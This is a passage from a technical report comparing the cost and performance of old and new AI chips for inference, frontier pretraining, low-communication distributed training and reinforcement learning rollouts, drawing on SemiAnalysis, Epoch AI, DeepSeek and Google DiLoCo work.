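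The rack loses its advantage at high speeds because operators reach those speeds by using small batches. A batch of four tokens uses at most 32 of the 256 experts in a layer, which leaves some chips idle and others overloaded. Operators therefore split every expert across the eight chips of one server instead of assigning whole experts to chips. Small batches also leave little data to move. With eight requests per chip, the exchange in the earlier example would take about two milliseconds even on the slow network.

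Agent work shows the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the lowest speed tested at $0.008 per million tokens on a GB300 rack, against $0.059 on a B200 server. At the two higher speeds, the rack cost 20 and 12 percent more than the server. On MiniMax M3, another large Chinese model, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers beat the racks on cost altogether. They blame a bottleneck in the software that directs requests to chips and a lack of well-tuned programs for spreading the model across many chips.

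SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares costs at 200 tokens per second per user, a speed for customers who want fast responses. In the long-prompt test on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the racks cost more than four times as much per token as a B300 server.

With long prompts, the fastest single-user result in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* also came from one eight-chip B200 server. The server generated 340 tokens per second on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, using TileRT, software that compiles the whole decode process into one continuously running program. The best conventional result was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. The TileRT server could handle only one request at a time.

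Most customers do not need such speeds. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 on the marketplace OpenRouter delivered around 35 tokens per second. The racks have a large advantage at that speed.

### Where older chips keep up

Old chips do best with models that fit on few of them. One such model is gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100* reports that, at 90 tokens per second per user, a B200 produced 5.7 times as many tokens as an H100 and cost about a quarter as much per token. SemiAnalysis also found that the H100 cost five times as much per token as a GB200 rack at 113 tokens per second. On DeepSeek-R1, at a slightly lower speed, the H100 cost 18 times as much per token as a GB300 rack.

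For a dense model of ordinary size, older generations of chips cost nearly the same per token. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated in April 2026 that generating a million tokens with Llama 3.3 70B at its own rental prices would cost $2.60 on an A100, $2.30 on an H100 and $2.28 on an H200. The A100 rented for little more than half as much as the H100 and has 60 percent of its memory bandwidth.

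Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was also about as cost-effective as the B200 on a very large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when few agents used it at once. With more agents, the H200 ran out of memory for KV caches and had to move them to the server's ordinary memory, which made the delays unreasonable.

Old chips are hardly an option for running Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks hardware at 50 tokens per second per user. The GB300 rack comes first with 8,047 tokens per second per chip, 32 percent ahead of the B300 server, and the ranking includes no H100 or H200. These older chips are missing partly because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, they would need specially written programs and a layout spread over 32 chips, and neither existed in August 2026.

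Software also affects the results for new chips. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI software framework, reports that GB300 racks processed about 2,200 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the model came out in April 2026, and 11,200 in June on the same hardware and at the same speed per user. In contrast, Patel and colleagues found that the H200's performance on DeepSeek-R1 had not changed in four months, since its software was already near the limit of what the chip could do. Some of the measured gap between generations therefore reflects where engineers spend their time, and a company with only old chips would have good reason to tune them better.

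### What a chip loses without 4-bit arithmetic

The B200 and B300 can calculate in FP4, but the H100 and H200 cannot, so 4-bit parameters reduce memory use on those older chips without speeding up their arithmetic. At peak, a B300 in FP4 is about seven times as fast as an H100 in FP8.

In practice, 4-bit arithmetic explains only a small part of the gap. Patel and colleagues measured up to 65 times the H100's throughput on a GB300 rack when both used 8 bits, and up to 100 times when the rack used 4 bits, so the shorter format raised the rack's peak throughput by about 50 percent. It helps most in prefill and in large batches, where arithmetic speed limits throughput.

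Shorter numbers may also reduce quality somewhat. In the benchmark's accuracy checks, DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher in 8 bits than in 4. Patel and colleagues caution that the checks use school-level maths problems, which are so easy for current models that a larger loss would not show up in the scores.

A chip can support the features that inference needs and still perform poorly when they are combined. AMD's MI355X handles FP4, separated prefill and decode, and distributed serving reasonably well one at a time. When Patel and colleagues combined them in February 2026, performance at high speeds was worse than on a single server, although their theoretical model predicted it would be much better. They blame AMD's software.

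The A100 has the same problem with an earlier format, FP8, which it cannot calculate in. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026*, an article from a company that rents out GPUs, warns that an A100 often costs more per token than an H100 running in FP8, even though the A100's hourly price is lower.

### Power, space and labour

To process a million tokens per second of DeepSeek-R1 traffic, counted as in the table, at 45 tokens per second per user, a company would need about 115 chips in GB300 racks. These would fill less than two racks and draw a quarter of a megawatt. With H100s, it would need about 1,350 chips in 170 servers, drawing 1.9 megawatts. At 97 tokens per second per user, it would need 180 chips and 0.4 megawatts with GB300 racks, or 6,500 chips, 810 servers and 8.9 megawatts with H100s.

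The same figures work out to 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2.1 per GB300 chip. The H100s use more power in total because so many are needed.

Operators also have to install, cable, monitor and repair every extra server. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, which estimates how many tokens a fleet of Ascend chips can process, lowers its theoretical figure to account for network delays, hardware failures and uneven workloads. The software work may be the larger burden. To reach their results on CloudMatrix, Zuo and colleagues rewrote the operations that move tokens between experts, designed the batch-splitting scheme and converted the model to INT8. Nvidia and open-source developers do much of this work for companies with new Nvidia racks.

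### Old chips and scarce chips

An old chip is not necessarily a weak one, since the H100 is older than the H20 but much faster. Rental prices are the main evidence on the separate question of whether chips stay useful as they age.

Those prices rose in 2026, though most observers had expected them to fall. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts that last until 2028. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

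This has also changed the argument about accounting. Financial analysts had criticised some cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, because they expected newer chips to make the old ones worthless much sooner. The contracts to 2028 would keep the first H100s in use for about six years. The A100 came out in 2020, and in November 2026 Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, still listed it at an average of $1.49 an hour, against about $2.73 for the H100.

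Older chips can be much worse at inference than their rents suggest. In August 2026, the median on-demand rent was $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300, according to Akash Network. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5. Since SemiAnalysis counts the B300 as almost twice as expensive to own, it must have done about 23 times as much work per chip. Renting an H100 only to serve models like this would therefore make little economic sense, because it costs 42 percent as much as a B300 and produces about 4 percent of the output.

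So renters must either have other uses for the H100 or be unable to get anything better, and evidence supports both explanations. SemiAnalysis writes that large mixtures of experts run best on systems like the GB300 rack, while H100s can offer the best value for training. This is almost the reverse of the common claim, but it concerns price, not whether old chips could train a frontier model. SemiAnalysis also reported that customers had already booked all the new capacity due online before August or September. Akash Network says H100 rents rose because capacity sold out and "not because the hardware got more valuable". Rents for the newer B200 also rose, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to Digital Citizen.

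In the August figures, the H200 rented for 32 percent more than the H100. The two have the same processor, so renters were paying for the H200's larger and faster memory, which suggests that inference plays a part.

For an owner who has already paid for an H100, only the running costs still matter. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 14 cents of electricity per hour. At 45 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek-R1, that comes to 5 cents per million tokens, less than the 7 cents that a GB300 rack costs in total. At 97 tokens per second, the H100's electricity alone costs 25 cents per million tokens, twice the rack's total cost per million. An operator who can buy racks should therefore stop using its H100s for fast service on such a model, even if the chips were free. An operator who cannot buy racks will keep its H100s running as long as customers pay more than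 the cost of electricity and upkeep.

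## Why pretraining a frontier model needs large, tightly networked clusters

In pretraining, all the chips work on one model and must synchronize its parameters at every step. When serving a model, by contrast, an operator can give each group of chips its own users, so a slow group delays only those users. The amount of arithmetic in pretraining determines how many chips a developer needs, and the way engineers divide it among the chips determines how fast the links between them must be.

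### One step on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, is a good example because the company published so much about its training. The training used 2,048 H800s and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each step processed 63 million tokens, about as much text as 500 novels, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that batch size, training took about 235,000 steps of 20 seconds each.

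At the start of each training step, the software divides the text among the chips. The chips predict each next token in the forward pass, then trace the errors from the last layer to the first in the backward pass to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction for every parameter. Several chips hold copies of the same parameters, but each processes different text, so their gradients differ. The chips average these gradients over the network and apply the same correction to every copy, so the copies are identical when the next step starts.

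The forward pass takes about two operations for each parameter that a token uses, and the backward pass about four. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the whole run took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training also needs more memory than inference. Besides the parameters, the chips must store the gradients, running averages of past gradients, and the results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. A model of V3's size therefore needs far more than one server just to start training.

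### What the chips send one another

Engineers can split pretraining work in five main ways, and large runs combine several. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists them in its training slides, describing data parallelism as "nearly free" and tensor parallelism as "chatty" and belonging inside one server.

| Way of splitting | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | When | Network it needs |
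|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model and its own share of the text | gradients | once per step | scale-out |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | each token's list of numbers | at each boundary between chips | scale-out |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every matrix in a layer | partial results | inside every layer | scale-up |
| Expert parallelism | a few experts from each layer | each token's list, to the experts and back | twice per layer | scale-up, or a carefully managed scale-out |
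| Sequence parallelism | one stretch of a long text | partial results of attention | inside every layer | usually scale-up |

In each training step, a chip exchanges far more expert traffic than gradient data. In inference, R1 sends a little over 13 MB of expert traffic per token. Training V3, which has the same design, takes about 27 MB per token because the backward pass repeats the exchange. Each chip handles about 31,000 tokens per step, which produces some 800 GB of expert traffic. If the experts were spread over eight servers, seven eighths of this would have to cross the InfiniBand network at 50 GB per second, which would take about 14 of the step's 20 seconds. The gradients come to only about 3 GB per chip if each copy of the model occupies 1,024 chips, and the same link can carry them in well under a second.

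A training cluster usually gives every chip a fast route to every other one. The AI company Imbue built a cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 servers, in which any two chips could exchange data at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second in each direction.

### Why one chip delays all the others

Every copy of the model needs the averaged gradients before it can continue, so all the chips wait for the slowest. If 2,047 chips finish their work in 20 seconds and an overheating one takes 25, the step takes 25 seconds and the other chips are idle for a fifth of that time.

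A chip that fails outright disrupts training more. In the simplest set-up, the whole cluster stops, and training resumes from the last saved copy of the parameters once the operator has replaced the chip. With "elastic" software, the cluster drops the group of chips that contains the failed one and continues with the rest, but it still has to pause to rearrange the work.

Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, gives the rule:

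time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure about every four hours, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. Failures reduce goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. In simulations of such clusters with elastic software, goodput was 88 percent at 150,000 chips, 58 percent at 1.2 million and 40 percent at 2.4 million. Without elastic software, it was 72, 27 and 18 percent.

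The team deliberately chose a pessimistic assumption of one failure per chip per year, but some chips may fail more often. Blablová and Rahman write that China's domestic AI chips tend to have many defects, which makes large training runs harder. Under the formula, doubling each chip's failure rate does as much damage as doubling the number of chips.

### The same run on H100s and on H20s

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is about 150 times the arithmetic used to train V3 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

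Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to do 6.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting, and even when busy they fall short of their peak speed. If 35 percent of the peak turns into useful work, the cluster needs a peak of 1.84 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That takes about 190,000 H100s at 990 TFLOP/s each, or about 1.24 million H20s at 148 TFLOP/s each.

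The 35 percent utilization figure is reasonable, perhaps a little low. V3's pretraining also used 35 percent of the operations its H800s could have done at peak FP16 speed over the 54 days. Newer software does better. According to LabIndex, Nvidia has trained a model of V3's size at 1,048 TFLOP/s per chip on GB200 racks and 1,233 on GB300 racks, roughly half of the chips' FP16 peak. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, reached up to 57.4 percent on Google's chips with a much smaller model. At 50 percent, the developer would need 130,000 H100s or 870,000 H20s, still a ratio of 6.7.

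That ratio assumes that the H20 cluster wastes no more of its time than the H100 cluster, but it would probably waste more because it has more chips that can fail. In the Google simulation, a cluster of 190,000 chips would have a goodput of about 86 percent, and one of 1.24 million less than 58 percent. The developer could add H20s to catch up, but they would also add failures. At 2.4 million chips, goodput would fall to 40 percent, and the H20s would still do about a tenth less work than the H100s. The replacement ratio would therefore be above 13, twice what the datasheets imply. This holds only if both types of chip fail once a year and the developer trains on one undivided cluster.

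Using more chips also increases network traffic. If each copy of the model takes up the same number of chips in both clusters, the H20 cluster holds 6.7 times as many copies, and each has to exchange a full set of gradients. The H20 kept the H100's fast NVLink connections, so each chip need not wait longer for its data, but the developer has to buy several times as many network cards, cables and switches. Chips with slower links, such as the Ascend 910C, would also spend more time waiting for data.

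The H100s would fill about 23,000 eight-chip servers and, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip that the inference figures implied, draw 260 megawatts. The H20s would fill 155,000 servers. Even if each H20 used half as much power as an H100, together they would draw about 870 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. They may have to be spread across several buildings or sites. A single run on H20s would also take more chips than the roughly one million Nvidia GPUs that legally reached China in 2024, by the estimates Blablová and Rahman cite.

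### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The H800 differs from the H100 in its slower NVLink connections. DeepSeek reports that they reach 160 GB per second in practice, about three times the speed of the InfiniBand network between its servers. Those InfiniBand links were as fast as the ones in Imbue's H100 cluster.

DeepSeek's engineers divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so one copy of the model took up 1,024 chips and the cluster had room for two copies. They did not use tensor parallelism, but by their own account, sending data to experts on other servers would still have taken about as long as the computation.

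DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this mainly by having chips send data while they compute. In an ordinary pipeline, text enters at the first layer, and the chips at either end are idle for part of the time. DeepSeek's method, DualPipe, feeds text in from both ends and pairs each forward pass with a backward pass, so a chip can compute for one while it sends data for the other. This requires each chip to hold two sets of parameters. The engineers also set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to move data.

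Next they reduced traffic on the slower network, InfiniBand. The model may send each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the experts inside. The chips also send each number representing a token in 8 bits instead of 16.

Most of the arithmetic ran in FP8 too. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products, which led to errors of up to nearly 2 percent in a test multiplication. To limit these errors, the engineers had the chip regularly copy the partial sums to a more precise part of the processor. In trials on smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

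DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining V3, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours costs $5.576 million. The company says this leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total is also a poor guide to how much hardware the company owned. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The V3 cluster would have been about 4 percent of those chips.

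V3's design supports DeepSeek's account of its training, though some people doubted the chip-hours the company reported. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's techniques suit chips with slow connections, and a developer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to invent them.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3 took on H800s. Llama is a dense model, so it used all 405 billion parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, an H800 did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as an H100. V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) probably accounts for some of that. Still, DeepSeek seems to have needed a lot of engineering but few extra chips to make up for the H800's slower NVLink.

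DeepSeek's training run is weaker evidence about chips like the H20, which are slow at the arithmetic itself. The run was also fairly small. Its 2,048 chips would need more than 22 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the example.

A model with many parameters does not necessarily need a large cluster. In August 2026 the open research project Marin began to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. In September, Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the run was going "almost boringly well". The run uses 11 GB200 racks, or 792 chips, and is planned to take three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Frontier developers need far more chips because they do hundreds of times as much arithmetic in the same few months.

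### Exchanging updates rarely

In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange gradients at every step, so a developer could not connect them with slow links. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that needs much less communication between groups of chips. Each group keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately on its own text for perhaps 100 steps, then sends out the change in its parameters. The software averages these changes across the groups, adds momentum from earlier rounds, applies the result to the old parameters and gives every group the new ones. Exchanging changes every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100. According to Epoch AI, the researchers went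 up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them afterwards gives a worse correction than averaging at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation.

Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with volunteers who could join and leave at any time. Out of every 4,096 changes to the model, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 at 32 bits each. Participants added the unsent changes to the next round. Because they exchanged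 updates only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times smaller than if they had sent full gradients at every step. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the waiting. A central program running on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever groups are ready and skips those that are late or broken, which catch up afterwards. In the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised goodput from 58 to 88 percent.

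This makes it easier to combine old and new chips. In a test on a small model, the Google team mixed two generations of its own TPU chips, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added random delays. Goodput was 84 percent when the groups waited for one another and 100 percent when they did not. The model trained without waiting did about as well on benchmarks.

### Training across several data centres

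*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over the same links. A single H100 in Imbue's cluster had its own link, at least 80 times as fast as those between the regions.

Companies with fast private connections can keep the groups of chips more closely coupled. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre and then split between two about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run kept over 96 percent of the original speed. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, but this delay matters little if the chips compute while the data is on its way. SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would do this on a larger scale by 2026, linking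 four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, the farthest about 50 miles from the others, into one training cluster of about a gigawatt.

The table lists the largest runs of each kind. DiLoCoX, from the company 0G, demonstrated a method at 107 billion parameters but did not produce a finished model for release. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier model from Prime Intellect.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Saving in traffic | Cost |
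|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s in 14 groups, over the internet | exchange every 100 steps, in 8 bits | 18 percent of the time spent on exchanges |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | not stated | 357 times less | no finished model to compare |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 160 B200s in 20 groups, over the internet | exchange every 30 steps, 146 times smaller | 5.5 percent of the time spent on exchanges |
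| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | TPUs in four US regions | about 240 times less bandwidth, in a simulation with eight data centres | average benchmark score of 64.1 percent instead of 64.4, in tests on Gemma 4 models |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 3,072 GPUs in two data centres | small, since the links were fast | less than 4 percent of speed |

The loss of quality is harder to measure than the loss of time. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. These results show that the method can produce a good model by the standards of 2023, when Llama 2 came out. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth as many as the frontier run in the example.

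Epoch AI draws on earlier DiLoCo research to estimate that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups, it suggests that a developer would need six times as many operations to compensate. The Google team found no clear loss with eight groups, but its models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the benchmark scores fluctuated by about a point, which could hide a modest loss. Nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale, so a developer planning such a run would have to allow for anything from no loss to the loss Epoch AI estimates.

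### How much this changes the claim

These methods relax the networking requirements between copies of the model, but the chips within each copy still have to exchange tokens or partial results in every layer. A group in the Covenant run needed only eight chips because the model was small enough to train on one server. A copy of V3 used 1,024 chips in DeepSeek's layout, and a copy of a model several times larger would probably need thousands of chips on a fast network.

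Some developers have also tried to split a single copy of a model across machines joined by slow links. Pluralis Research put different layers on different machines and compressed the data passed between them by up to 100 times, which was enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters. This approach may suit larger models better. According to Epoch AI, doubling the length of the lists of numbers passed between layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

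Pretraining therefore does not strictly need one tightly connected cluster. A frontier developer could divide its 190,000 H100s among, say, eight well-connected sites with some extra computing, but it would still need all the chips. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop internet training from reaching the frontier, but it doubts that loosely organised groups can gather enough chips. The largest network it found was running about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre, and it does not expect such networks to catch up this decade. A large company or government that already owns chips in many places would not have this problem.

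Splitting the run across independent groups of chips helps weaker chips more than strong ones, because weaker chips need larger clusters, which lose more time to failures. With eight groups in each case, the Google figures imply that about 1.4 million H20s would match 190,000 H100s, a ratio of about 7.5. On undivided clusters, even 2.4 million H20s were not enough. Low-communication training removes most of the extra loss from using more chips, but it does not change the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds.

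Better distributed training also makes it harder to tell training and inference apart from outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs by limiting the bandwidth in and out of groups of, for example, 128 chips. The limit would let text tokens through but not gradients. They warn that better distributed training would weaken this kind of check. In the Covenant run, each group of eight chips sent out about 2 GB every 20 minutes. If the same chips wrote 10,000 tokens per second for users instead, they would send about 50 MB in that time. A limit between those two amounts could still work, but it would have to be far tighter than one meant to stop ordinary training.

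### Arithmetic, bandwidth and software

For a given model and training method, the number of operations and the chips' peak speed set a minimum chip time that software cannot reduce. Even with perfect software, the H20 cluster would need 6.7 times as many chips. Link speed is also fixed, but software can change how much data crosses a link and whether the chips wait for it. DeepSeek's engineers took this a long way by building their own training system and writing instructions at a lower level than Nvidia's usual tools.

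Developers using Nvidia chips face some of the same difficulties. Marin's team had to write its own expert parallelism because Google's JAX software, which it used, had no mature version for GPUs. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, relieving a bottleneck in memory, communication or arithmetic often creates a new one in one of the others. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (November 2026) describes how flexible software made it possible to pretrain a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe, which people had thought impractical partly because of the connections between chips.

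Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Its CANN platform came out in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of frequent crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them move their training programs over. Huawei has pretrained models on several thousand Ascend chips, so the software makes training harder but does not prevent it.

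Figures for the 910C roughly separate the two causes. On paper, the chip has about 76 percent of the H100's FP16 speed, but in DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance. Of the 40-point gap, 24 points come from the chip's design. The other 16 probably come largely from software, though memory and links may contribute.

The network is partly a hardware limit and partly a software problem. Huawei plans to join 8,192 chips into one fast system. Connecting thousands of chips to one another at full speed would cost too much, so nearby chips will have faster links than distant ones (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Training software will therefore have to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data, such as running the experts in one layer, to nearby chips, and send only light traffic, such as gradients, over the longer routes.

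Better software could raise the 910C from 60 percent of an H100's performance to about 76 percent. Further gains would require better chips or more of them, and Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's 2026 chip output will have about 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

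## How reinforcement learning and reasoning models blur the line

In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time usually goes into generating rollouts, which is inference. A developer can therefore do much of the work on chips that would be a poor choice for pretraining.

### One round of reinforcement learning

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect applied reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model began each round by writing 16 answers to each of 256 maths and coding problems, or 4,096 rollouts (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Writing these answers is mostly decode, so memory bandwidth usually matters most.

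Programs then scored the rollouts by checking the maths against known results and running tests on the code. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a small deduction for missing a target length. When no program can check an answer, developers often use a second model as the judge, which takes little chip time. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that four H800s reserved for a judge were busy 7.4 percent of the time.

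Next comes the update. The training software compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If four of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it. The software makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. It weights each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability of the token under the current parameters ÷ its probability under the old parameters

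The software caps this ratio, so one round cannot change the model too much. As in pretraining, the chips run a forward and a backward pass and average their gradients. If all 16 answers get the same score, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect kept generating until it had a full batch of useful answers, which required more inference.

Finally, the updated parameters go back to the chips that generate outputs, and the next round starts. In large runs, this means sending several terabytes to thousands of chips at intervals of a few minutes to tens of minutes, according to *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that ByteDance uses for its own models.

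### How much of the time goes to inference

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six, so generation would be a quarter of the arithmetic if every rollout went into one update. Generation takes far more than a quarter of the time, mainly because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the shares on models with 32 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues timed a much smaller model learning to fix software as an agent, working over many turns and using tools. *CTRL* (2026), from November, gives shares for a run in which the same chips alternate between the two jobs.

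| Run | Generating rollouts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, maths, up to 16,000 tokens per answer | 91% | 9% for scoring and updating |
| He and colleagues, code, up to 16,000 tokens per answer | 84% | 16% for scoring and updating |
| He and colleagues, 32,000 tokens per answer or more | over 95% | under 5% |
| Gao and colleagues, software agent, 8 billion parameters | 54% | 23% updating, 15% starting test environments, 8% other |
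| *CTRL*, chips that alternate | about 56% | 39% updating, 5% switching between jobs |

The share depends mostly on how long the answers are. Answers also get longer during training, because longer reasoning earns the model more points. In the maths run, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 rounds.

Agents spend part of each round waiting for work done outside the AI chips. In the software run, each attempt needed its own test environment on ordinary processors, and when some environments failed to start, the average round rose from 366 to 513 seconds.

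These figures are shares of time on one group of chips. Alibaba trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs, using separate groups for generation and updates, with five chips on generation for every one on updates. Prime Intellect used about four times as much computing for inference as for training.

### Generating on other chips, in other places

Generating rollouts and training on them suit different hardware. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on H800s and generated the rollouts on 32 H20s in another data centre, connected by an 80-gigabit line. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this produced 23 to 31 percent more training samples per dollar of hardware than using H800s for everything. Sending the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model over the same line added less than 10 seconds per round, under 2 percent of the time.

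Their example favours the H20 because the model wrote long answers to short maths and coding problems. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, at about the same total cost. On maths problems, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On FrozenLake, a game the model plays over 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s. If output grows in proportion to the number of chips, one H800 is worth about 1.5 to 2.4 H20s on the maths problems and up to 5.7 on the game.

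The game is harder for the H20 because the model has to read new input at every turn, which means more prefill even though the chips reuse the KV cache from earlier turns. This makes the H20 look less suitable for agents than the coding sessions analysed earlier suggested, though a game played by an 8-billion-parameter model may not be typical of agent work.

Gao and colleagues then trained on a mixture of tasks, with 32 H800s doing the updates in every case. They compared three sets of chips for generation that cost about the same:

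- 72 H800s
- 208 H20s
- 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with the maths and simple games sent to the H20s

The mixed set was the fastest. Rounds took 1.12 to 1.37 times as long with H800s alone, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as long with H20s alone. At least for this mixture, memory-rich chips worked well as an addition but poorly as a complete replacement.

Using separate chips for generation and updates can also leave some idle, because either group may have to wait for the other. *CTRL* tested this on four H100s. The chips were active 83 percent of the time when two generated and two did updates, and 96 percent when all four shared both jobs. Separation is worthwhile when the two groups can be different kinds of chip, or when one site cannot hold them all. According to Ye and colleagues, companies buy chips in batches and put them in different places, so the data centre that trains the model may have no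 chips suited to inference.

### Why distance matters less than in pretraining

According to *AuroraRL* (2026), pretraining across several sites requires all of them to exchange updates, while in reinforcement learning one group of chips does all the updates. The distant chips only need that group's latest parameters, and they send back text, which is tiny by comparison. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning needs many more forward passes per update than pretraining, so the chips communicate less often for the same amount of work.

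Prime Intellect generated rollouts on volunteers' machines around the world, some of them full servers of H100s. Sending out the 62 GB of parameters took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Each round of updates took about 22 minutes, so the chips could keep working during the transfer. The trained model scored 78.8 percent on the 2024 AIME maths competition, up from 76.6 percent for QwQ-32B, but did slightly worse than QwQ on a test of following instructions. The AIME gain was small, but QwQ had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

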